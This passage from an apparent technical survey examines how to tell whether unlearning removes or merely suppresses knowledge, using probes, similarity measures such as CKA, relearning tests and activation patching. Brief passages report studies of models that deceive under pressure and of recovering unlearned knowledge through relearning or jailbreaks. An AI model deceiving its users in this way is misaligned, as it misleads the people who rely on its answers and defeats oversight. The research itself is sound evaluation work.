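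To find out whether real unlearning leaves models in this state, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix at each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and had these probes write answers to the remaining questions. In one case, a Llama 2 model edited with NPO answered 2004 instead of 2005, while the probe at layer 28 produced the correct year. Models edited with RMU had seemed clean when tested with linear probes that chose among multiple-choice answers, but the probes that wrote out answers recovered a good deal from them. Here too, only what a probe recovers beyond what it would recover from a retrained model counts as residue.

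A model can stop producing something long before it stops representing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they still represented a deleted rule in the same way as its permitted synonyms and could use it to predict what came next.

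In *t* training steps, a steady push moves a weight by about η*t*, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Random pushes that partly cancel move it by only about η√*t*. The time needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady pushes and 1/η² for random ones. Luo and colleagues found that suppression followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second, which suggests that the representations wore away through accumulated noise. If unlearning behaves similarly, a developer who stops as soon as the outputs look right will have achieved only suppression. Unlearning may behave differently, however, because most unlearning methods attack the target, while the training Luo and colleagues used had no term that attacked the deleted rules.

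### A probe for memorised passages

A probe that separates one memorised passage from one other text may be detecting only a difference in wording. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, address this by testing each probe on a passage that was not used to train it. They start with passages that a model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, and write two paraphrases of each in the same style that the model can't recite. The licence begins "Permission is hereby granted". One paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". They put 24 neutral openings in front of every text to add variety.

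They then leave out one passage, train a linear probe to separate the other memorised passages from their first paraphrases, and test it on the left-out passage and its first paraphrase. LOO_true is the average result over every choice of left-out passage. To succeed, the probe has to detect something that memorised passages share.

Two nulls show how much of this score to discount. Shuffling the training labels gives about 0.5. For the other null, LOO_pure, they repeat the whole procedure with the first paraphrases against the second. Since the model has memorised neither, any success must come from differences in wording or style. The measure of memorisation is the gap

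*g* = LOO_true − LOO_pure

On Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters and six layers, the gap grows with depth:

| Layer | LOO_true | LOO_pure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | 0.430 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | 0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.537 |

The mean gap is 0.347. It is 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 for Mistral-7B. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, LOO_pure reaches about 0.8, so an accuracy of 0.8 on memorised passages there would be no evidence of memorisation.

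### The result from an untrained model

Rupa and Andy also ran the test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, using a pool of seven passages. The mean gap on this pool was 0.323 for the trained model and 0.188 for the random one. A random network has memorised nothing, so its gap has to come from the texts. LOO_pure is supposed to remove such effects, but it can only do this if the original differs from its paraphrase in the same ways as the two paraphrases differ from each other. For the MIT licence, both paraphrases deny permissions that the original grants, so they may well have more in common with each other than with the original.

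If the two effects add, memorisation accounts for about 0.135 of the trained model's 0.323 gap. Rupa and Andy reply that the gaps occur at different depths. The random model's gap is largest at the first layer (0.327) and slightly negative at the sixth, while the trained model's reaches 0.643 at the fourth and is still 0.241 at the sixth. This supports their case but doesn't settle it, because training also gives the deeper layers better features for wording and meaning.

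Their other controls are more persuasive. When they matched memorised and control texts for vocabulary, accuracy on unseen texts fell to between 0.590 and 0.727, still above chance. They also built a pool of 30 passages known to be in Pythia's training data and compared them with control passages from the same data, which the model reproduced much less accurately. The gap there peaked at 0.413, although 28 of the 30 passages were from GitHub. Something beyond wording seems to carry over between memorised passages, but the headline gap of 0.347 overstates it.

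### Accuracy below chance

An edit can push a probe's accuracy below 50%, the level expected when the information is gone. Suppose that each memorised passage originally scores 2 points higher than its paraphrase along some direction, and that an edit makes it score 2 points lower than the paraphrase. The original probe now gets every answer wrong. An auditor who saw 0% might report complete erasure, although reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct.

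Rupa and Andy found below-chance probe accuracy after applying their unlearning method, probe-geometry alignment, which shrinks the difference between memorised and control texts along the direction a probe uses. At Pythia-70M's last layer, a newly fitted probe had an accuracy of 0.000. They interpret this as a reversed signal and recommend reporting max(acc, 1 − acc), which turns 0.000 into 1.000.

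A simple reversal cannot be the whole explanation, because a newly fitted probe would learn the new sign. Leave-one-out testing can produce the same score in another way. Suppose the edit leaves three passages whose differences from their paraphrases are 2, −1 and −1, with each pair centred on zero:

| Passage left out | Its difference | Mean difference of the other two | Probe's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
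| A | 2 | −1 | Wrong |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | Wrong |

Because the differences add up to zero, those from the training passages, taken together, always point the opposite way from the one left out. Accuracy is therefore 0 and the corrected accuracy is 1. But memorised and control texts have the same average, so a linear probe trained on all three pairs would have nothing to learn from, and reversing its sign would not help with a fourth passage. An edit that pushes the differences towards zero could create this pattern. Testing on passages that neither the edit nor the probe had used would show which explanation is right.

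The correction also favours useless probes. If a probe with no information gets each of seven left-out passages right or wrong at random, its accuracy averages 0.5, but its corrected accuracy does not:

| Passages right | Probability | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 7 | 2/128 | 1.000 |
| 1 or 6 | 14/128 | 0.857 |
| 2 or 5 | 42/128 | 0.714 |
| 3 or 4 | 70/128 | 0.571 |

A useless probe's corrected score averages 0.656, the same as in a simulation by Rupa and Andy, and one useless probe in eight scores at least 0.857. Researchers should therefore compare a corrected score with a permutation null. They shuffle the labels many times, refit and correct the probe each time, and count how often the result is at least as high as the real score. Anyone who reports the best of several layers must also take the best layer in each shuffle. In 5% of shuffles, the best score across layers 2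 to 6 of Pythia-70M was about 0.929 or higher.

### Results after unlearning, weight editing and distillation

That threshold makes the results for Pythia-70M hard to interpret. The table gives corrected accuracy at the last layer after four unlearning methods. Recall loss is the fall in the log-probability of memorised text, in natural-log units per token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

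| Edit | Recall loss | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191.1 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,198.5 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491.1 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285.3 | 0.857 |
| "I don't know" training | 1.05 | 240.6 | 0.929 |

With seven passages and seven controls, 0.929 is 13 right out of 14 and 0.857 is 12, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only one text. Even the unedited model's score only equals the threshold. That threshold is stricter than a single layer chosen in advance would require, but a test this small could easily miss partial removal. The gradient ascent result is also suspicious, because the method wrecked the model but left the probe's score unchanged, as one would expect if the probe relied partly on wording.

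Rupa and Andy ran the same four methods and SimNPO, a simplified NPO, on a tiny transformer that had learned one secret sentence. The probe's score stayed at 1.000 after each of the five methods. They acknowledge that a probe always reaches 1.000 when a model holds only one secret, so these scores have no useful null to compare them against.

Their experiments on a tiny transformer with nine secrets give stronger evidence, because they include a model that never memorised the secrets. At its best layer, the probe scored 0.661 on that model and 1.000 on the one that had memorised them. MEMIT, a method that rewrites the weights storing an association, cut the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to 0.000084, but the probe still scored 1.000. They also used distillation, training the memorising model to imitate the outputs of the one that never memorised the secrets. Recall fell to 0.000026,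 but the probe still scored 0.922. The distilled model's activations therefore still differed from those of a model without the secrets, even though its outputs had come to match.

These probes detect a sign of memorisation, not the mechanism of recall. When Rupa and Andy projected out the probe's direction at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, the gap there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages. No passage lost more than 0.116 in log-probability per token, a drop that would make each token about 11% less likely. Testing what an activation causes requires an intervention such as patching.

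A probe score at chance also doesn't prove that the model has lost a text. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new secret until it gave each token a probability of about 99%. The probe for naturally memorised passages still scored this secret at chance (0.500) at almost every layer. Benchmarks such as TOFU also use fine-tuning to teach models facts, so an evaluator can't assume that a probe built on one kind of memory will detect the other.

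### Old probes and refitted probes

Distinguishing moved information from lost information requires two probes for each concept. The evaluator takes the old probe from the original model and applies it unchanged to the edited model, then trains the refitted probe on the edited model's activations.

| Old probe | Refitted probe | Likely state of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Still in place |
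| Fails | Succeeds | Moved to another direction |
| Fails | Fails | Lost, or no longer readable by this kind of probe |
| Succeeds | Fails | Still in place, with a badly trained refitted probe |

The rotated three-dimensional model described earlier belongs in the second row.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting as the accuracy of a probe fitted to the earlier model minus that of a probe refitted to the later one. This measure counts only lost information and ignores information that is only encoded differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that 1,500 further steps of ordinary training brought the accuracy of old probes close to chance, although the information remained fully recoverable. Undoing a rotation restored about half of the lost accuracy, and the rest required a more general linear map.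 A different training objective in the same paper made newly trained probes fail as well, without changing perplexity.

Results are harder to interpret when refitting a probe recovers only part of its lost score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), further training on a coding task lowered an old probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe scored 0.792. The paper warns against treating the 0.078 recovered by refitting as rotation and the remaining 0.072 as information loss. Fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones and then applying the old probe can provide more evidence. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) did this for image classifiers that had since learned new tasks. The map restored most of the old accuracy but usually not all of it, which suggests some real loss.

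A probe trained on the original model can fail on the edited one for trivial reasons. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the prompt it was trained on and between 0.16 and 0.73 with adapted prompts. But padding the prompt to the same length also lowered its score. The equivalent control for unlearning would be to fine-tune the original model on harmless text for the same number of steps.

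A refitted probe may learn something other than the target. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes for truth in models that deceive in some situations. One refitted probe and one old probe both scored 1.000 when the model had no reason to deceive, but when it did have a reason, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986. In another of the paper's experiments, however, the old direction scored 0.282 on a new task where refitted probes reached 1.000. An evaluator therefore needs both old and refitted probes, along with test cases in which the target and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together.

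Studies of edited models point mostly to suppression. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), training models on random labels to make them forget skills hardly affected refitted linear probes. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, reduced deception under pressure in two large reasoning models from over 50% to under 3%. Probes showed that the models still represented the pressure, with a shift in the opposite direction in late layers. The surviving signal was consistent with the aim, which was for the models to notice the pressure and answer honestly anyway. However, ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

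### Probing for damage

The same tests can measure damage if the evaluator also fits probes for neighbouring concepts and controls, using the same number of examples for each as for the target. If the old probes fail on all three but refitted probes succeed, that would mean the edit has shifted the whole representation without destroying these concepts. If refitted probes fail on the neighbours but succeed on the controls, the edit has selectively damaged the neighbours.

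Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, did part of this for seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a new linear classifier on each edited model's features, using the original labels of all ten classes. The table shows these probes' accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the model's own accuracy on the nine retained classes.

| Model | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes | Model's output, retained classes |
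|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | 98.11 | 98.35 |
| Retrained | 45.14 | 98.26 | 98.74 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 98.08 | 98.98 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38 | 85.19 | 84.27 |
| UNSIR | 54.18 | 23.91 | 27.55 |
| SSD | 70.24 | 97.37 | 97.39 |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | 96.50 | 96.90 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 97.45 | 97.87 |
| POUR-P | 83.38 | 98.10 | 98.36 |

SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR all come close to the retrained model on the forgotten class, but of the three, only SCRUB preserves the retained classes. Boundary Shrink damages them, and UNSIR damages them severely. Retraining the final classifier does not repair UNSIR's model, so at least part of the damage is in the features. SSD, Amnesiac and the two POUR methods do little harm to the retained classes but leave the forgotten class much easier to decode than retraining does.

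Probe scores depend on how long the probe trains. Yong and colleagues found that a probe recognised the forgotten class 45% of the time in a retrained model, while Habbati and colleagues found 92% with the same network design and dataset. Yong and colleagues trained their probes for only ten passes through the data, which may account for much of the difference. Their own results suggest that this was too few. UNSIR's model classifies 27.55% of retained pictures correctly using a linear final layer. A linear probe on the same features should be able to do at least as well, but theirs reached only 23.91%. Scores from probes trained in different ways are therefore not comparable.

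Averaging scores across the nine retained classes also hides which classes were damaged. If an edit that removed aeroplanes cut bird recognition from 98% to 53% and affected nothing else, the average would drop by only five points. Separate scores for birds and for an unrelated class such as frogs would reveal the damage.

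## Comparing overall geometry before and after an edit

A probe needs labelled examples and tests for one concept at a time. To measure how much an edit has changed a model overall, researchers feed the same unlabelled inputs to the original and edited models and compare the activations. Comparing the change on forget-set inputs with the change on retain-set inputs also gives a rough idea of how selective the edit was.

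### Four measures of change

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two sets of activations are in overall geometry, from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let the matrix X hold the original model's activations at one layer, with one row per input, and let Y hold the edited model's. After subtracting each column's average,

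CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which each pair contributes its dot product in one model times its dot product in the other. CKA is therefore high when inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by one constant leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not extend this to every invertible linear map. A measure with that property gives the same score to almost any two sets of activations if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

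In their study of unlearned language models, Xu and colleagues combine CKA with three other measures, two of which use principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' first principal components. Xu and colleagues interpret a value near −1 as a reversal of direction, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −1 may mean no change.

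PCA shift tracks the average activation in the plane of the original model's first two principal components. The mean PCA distance is how far this activation moves in that plane, averaged over all layers. It has no upper limit and depends on the size of the model's activations.

The fourth measure, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, concerns weights instead of activations. For each weight *w* it is

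average over inputs of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)²

which measures how strongly a small change to that weight would affect the probability of the correct output *y*. A low value has two possible causes. The model may already predict *y* with near certainty, or the weight may have stopped influencing the output.

### A weak direction and a strong one

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, each encoding one concept and each averaging zero. The first has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. If an edit deletes the second coordinate, CKA is

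100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

If it deletes the first coordinate instead, CKA is 1 / √(100² + 1²), or about 0.01. The table adds some other edits.

| Edit | CKA | PCA similarity | PCA distance | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weak coordinate | 0.99995 | 1 | 0 | The weak concept |
| Delete the strong coordinate | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | The strong concept |
| Multiply the weak coordinate by 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | None |
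| Swap the two coordinates | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Halve every activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Add 5 to the strong coordinate | 1 | 1 | 5 | None |

The first edit is a perfect removal if the target lies in the weak coordinate, but it destroys a neighbour if one lies there instead. All three measures would show no change in either case. The third edit loses nothing, since dividing by 100 undoes it, but CKA falls almost to zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes pairs of representations for which a linear map predicts one perfectly from the other while their CKA tends to zero.

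### Testing the measures

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked whether this weakness matters in a real network. They wanted a measure to respond only to changes that affect what a model can do. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the weakest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

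| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy and guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the usable information was lost before CKA showed a difference. Because an edited model starts from the original's weights, the threshold can be stricter, such as the change caused by an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning. That would help with moderately weak directions, but not with one as weak as in the example above.

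Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. For normalised activations it ranges from 0 to 2. Deleting the weak coordinate in the example gives a Procrustes distance of 0.0099, but 1 − CKA is only 0.00005. CKA changes less because it sums the squares of the singular values (measures of the strength of each shared direction), which makes the strong directions dominate, while Procrustes distance sums the singular values themselves.

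PWCCA is a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose values correlate as closely as possible. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that CKA is much the same calculation with extra weight on high-variance directions. PWCCA lacks that weighting, so it is more sensitive to weak directions but also to noise. In a test on two BERT models with different seeds, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. PWCCA is therefore a poor choice for comparing an edited model with a retrained one, because the retrained model usually starts from different random weights.

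Ding and colleagues preferred Procrustes distance because it did consistently well. When they deleted components, its rank correlation with lost probe accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.75 for CKA. CKA was slightly better (0.91 compared with 0.89) when the activations came from different layers. All three measures also partly predicted how BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds would differ in accuracy on one set of unusual sentences, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.57. None of them predicted accuracy differences well on harder tests, such as sentences designed to test numerical reasoning.

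CKA can also fall when a model's behaviour has not changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a group of inputs whose activations all move in the same direction while the rest stay put. As the group moves further away, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the group's average ÷ average squared length) × √D

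Here ρ is the group's share of the inputs, D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary, and all lengths are measured before the move, with the overall average at zero. If the forget set makes up 10% of the inputs, the first ratio in brackets is 0.1, and D is 25, then CKA approaches 0.06. Yet the output does not change if the next layer ignores the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues proved that the same linear classifier can still separate the two groups with the same margin, and that moving a single outlier far enough can bring CKA close to zero. In experiments, they raised or lowered CKA almost arbitrarily with little effect on the networks' behavior.

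Unlearning methods such as RMU deliberately push forget-set activations in one direction, so the choice of inputs largely determines the centered kernel alignment (CKA) score. If an edit adds the same vector to every forget-set activation, CKA on the forget set alone stays at 1, because subtracting the average cancels the shift, but CKA on the forget and retain sets together may fall sharply.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual formula gives inflated scores when there are few inputs, which is also a problem for small forget sets. If activations are purely random and have *d* numbers each, two unrelated sets score about *d*/(*d* + *n*) on *n* inputs, or 0.91 when *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 400. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller, but an evaluator should still use the unbiased version of the formula.

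### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues applied their four measures mainly to two language models. They made Yi-6B forget GitHub code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen-2.5-7B forget maths problems. They used gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, along with variants of the first two that also protect the retain set. They also tested RMU, three newer methods and five more models. Some models received a single unlearning request, and others received up to 100 in succession.

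After each edit, Xu and colleagues tested relearning by briefly fine-tuning the model to see how much of the lost accuracy returned. They limited the relearning data to the size of the forget set and took it from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. They call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy collapses on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level. These two distinctions give four regimes, although no numerical thresholds separate them. The table gives an example of each from Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

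| Regime | Edit | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Relearning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with retain-set protection, 1 request | 71.0 / 58.5 | about 77 / 65 | Forget set |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | Forget set |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | Forget set |
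| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | WAGLE, 50 requests | 27.8 / 51.4 | 31.5 / 53.5 | Unrelated text |

WAGLE restricts the update to the most influential weights. Xu and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

Relearning revealed differences that other attacks did not. One Yi-6B model scored 0% on the forget set after 100 gradient-ascent requests. Compressing its weights, rephrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak or supplying five examples from the forget set never raised the score above 0.03%, but relearning raised it to 78.2%.

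In the second and third rows of the table, the model appears badly damaged after unlearning, but it recovers in only one of them. The internal measures already differed before relearning. Mean PCA distance on the forget set was 11.5 in the reversible case and 133.2 in the irreversible one. With aggressive gradient ascent, CKA dropped close to zero in most layers and stayed there after relearning, and Fisher values in the middle and deep layers fell by several orders of magnitude. After a single unlearning request, by contrast, CKA and PCA similarity were close to 1 throughout the model.

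Xu and colleagues conclude that mean PCA distance can predict whether forgetting is reversible. That holds for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, but in their own results no single distance threshold classifies edits correctly across models and methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient-ascent edit with a distance of 2.56 was reversible, with accuracy returning from 0.0% to 77.2%, while an NPO edit with a distance of 1.26 recovered only from 20.6% to 43.6%. Qwen3-14B still scored 75.2% on the forget set at a distance of 25.9.

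### Drift on forget and retain data

A selective edit should move forget-set activations much further than retain-set activations. Xu and colleagues report the mean PCA distance for both, and dividing the forget-set distance by the retain-set distance gives a rough measure of selectivity. UnDIAL, a newer unlearning method, trains a model to imitate its own outputs after lowering the scores of the target tokens.

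| Edit | Learning rate | Forget drift | Retain drift | Ratio | Forget accuracy before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁵ | 133.2 | 121.5 | 1.1 | 0.05 → 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 5×10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 → 80.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁶ | 9.6 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 16.8 → 80.8 |
| WAGLE | 4×10⁻⁵ | 26.0 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 27.8 → 31.5 |
| WAGLE | 2×10⁻⁵ | 11.8 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 37.8 → 46.9 |
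| UnDIAL | 5×10⁻⁶ | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 27.4 → 79.1 |
| RMU | 5×10⁻⁶ | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 22.1 → 78.5 |
| RMU | 3×10⁻⁵ | 40.3 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 → 45.5 |

Gradient ascent at the highest learning rate moved the forget and retain sets almost equally. This suggests diffuse damage and is consistent with the complete loss of accuracy on both sets. WAGLE at its higher rate moved the forget set three times as far as the retain set and kept most of the retain-set accuracy. It was less selective on two other models, with forget-to-retain ratios of 1.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.0 on Llama-3-8B.

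An edit can have a high ratio without removing the target. UnDIAL's ratio was almost the same as WAGLE's best, yet relearning restored everything UnDIAL had suppressed. A low ratio does not prove diffuse damage, since Kaleem found similarly low ratios for LEACE. Retain drift is also an average over many texts, so it could be small even if a few neighbours had moved far.

The ratio of forget drift to retain drift is highly uncertain. Xu and colleagues repeated the gradient-ascent experiments with four random seeds, shuffling the order of the requests. At the highest learning rate, the 95% confidence interval is 60 to 206 for forget drift and 60 to 183 for retain drift. Dividing opposite ends of these intervals gives ratios from 0.3 to 3.4, which includes WAGLE's 3.1. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because a run that moves the forget set unusually far is likely to move the retain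 set far too. Xu and colleagues do not report ratios for individual runs, which would resolve this, or confidence intervals for WAGLE. The contrast between 1.1 and 3.1 is therefore suggestive at best.

### Why irreversibility depends on the relearning data

Xu and colleagues call the WAGLE result only "seemingly irreversible", and another of their experiments shows why they are cautious. They took one Yi-6B model that scored 0% on the forget set after gradient ascent and varied the data used for relearning. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the forget set.

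| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Relearning with a tenth of the forget set undid most of this edit, but a test with only a small amount of unrelated text would have made it look irreversible. For WAGLE, Xu and colleagues relearned with unrelated text or half the usual amount of retain data, and never with the forget set. The edit withstood these weak attempts at recovery, but it might not withstand a stronger one.

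Relearning on the forget set can teach the model the material afresh. To distinguish recovery from new learning, the study would need to put a retrained model through the same fine-tuning, and it has no retrained model. Unrelated text can't teach the target, so the 65.7% in the last column must come from something the model kept. But much of that could be general language ability, which helps predict any text and which gradient ascent had also badly damaged.

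Relearning can also damage the model. Xu and colleagues appear to have used the same learning rate for unlearning and relearning. After six NPO unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B solved 24.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and relearning cut this to 2.0%. Xu and colleagues cite this edit as an example of easily reversed forgetting, but relearning didn't raise accuracy on the forget set, which was 71.6% before and 71.2% after. Relearning, rather than the edit, may therefore have caused some of the failures to recover at high learning rates.

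### Adding a retrained model to the comparison

Retraining is practical for image classifiers, so researchers can check whether an edit moves a model towards the retrained one or merely away from the original. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured CKA just before the final layer, using several other image datasets. The table gives CKA for one of these, Office-Home, and percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

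| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, retained classes | CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 0.898 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 0.916 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.907 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 73.9 | 0.856 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 0.689 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 0.097 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 0.083 |
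| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 0.063 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each forgotten picture to the retained class that the original model considered most likely. Its CKA similarity to the retrained model is 0.916, only slightly above the 0.898 of the original model, which has forgotten nothing. DUCK, which moves forgotten pictures towards the nearest wrong class, is the only other method to beat the original. Contrastive unlearning and SCRUB produce models that are less similar to the retrained model than the original is. Gradient ascent, SalUn and random labels produce models that fail on most retained classes and resemble neither the original nor the retrained model, so they would look like the most thorough removals if we measured only distance from the original.

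Kim and colleagues found that every edited model was closer to the original than to the retrained model. Changing only the final layer gave similar results to the full edits, which suggests that the successful methods mostly alter that layer and leave the features below it alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the edited models because they inherit the original's weights, while the retrained model started from random ones. The retrained model's score of 1 comes from comparing it with itself. A second retrained model would score lower, and without that score we can't tell how close to 1 a perfect edit should come.

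Removing random classes is also a weak test, because the retrained model can learn much the same features from similar classes that remain. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, removing the ImageNet classes most similar to the images used to measure CKA. This made the original and retrained models less similar. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK continued to match the retrained model's outputs, but their internal similarity to it declined.

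Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, make the same three-way comparison and deal with random variation by using 20 models of each kind. They record how strongly each input activates each leading principal component, and group similar patterns from different models into features. They then look for a counterpart to each of the retrained models' features in the edited models. If the best match has correlation ρ, and γ is the correlation that counts as a full match, the penalty is

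√(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²)

The total gives stronger features more weight. In a test of eight unlearning methods on CIFAR-100, some left models close to the original, and others moved them far away without bringing them near the retrained models. Matching a retrained model is difficult partly because it may have learned features that the original never had. Dolgova and colleagues prove that leaving out even a tiny share of the data can cause this.

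They also explain why geometry should matter for relearning. Suppose two models have identical outputs, and one trains only the final layer of each for a single step on input *i*. The output for another input *j* then changes by

−η × (activation for *i* · activation for *j*) × *g*

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for input *i*, which is the same in both models. The change depends on the dot product between the two inputs' activations, and these dot products are what CKA compares. Two models that agree on every output can therefore disagree after one step if their dot products differ.

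The differences also affected what the models could learn next. Dolgova and colleagues trained a new final layer on each model to recognise pictures of flowers, and measured how much of the retrained models' features was missing on those pictures.

| Model | Missing features (0 = none) | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
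| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

On these pictures, none of the eight methods produced a model closer to the retrained models than the original was. The methods were not meant to make the models forget flowers in general, so the lost accuracy is collateral damage. Adding the missing features back to the SalUn models recovered most of that accuracy, while adding random features did not.

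## Patching activations between the original and the edited model

Probes and similarity scores describe an edited model's activations, but they don't show whether a network can use what the activations contain. Activation patching tests this. A researcher copies activations from one run into another, runs the remaining layers, and measures how the output changes. For example, the edited model's activations at one layer can be copied into the original model. If the original still produces the fact the edit was meant to remove as readily as before, the edit has probably left the fact in place at that layer.

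### Patching within one model

The usual form of the method compares two prompts in the same model. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and stores the activations, then runs the second prompt but substitutes a stored activation at one layer and token position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends expressing the result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

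(patched − second run) / (first run − second run)

If the log-odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 2 after patching, the patch has closed 6/8, or 75%, of the gap.

The direction of copying determines what activation patching tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation from a run with the right answer into one without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The guide gives the example of a hypothetical circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace" using an attention head and a neuron one layer later. Corrupting the words, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone is sufficient to repair it, because the restored value already reflects the earlier computation.

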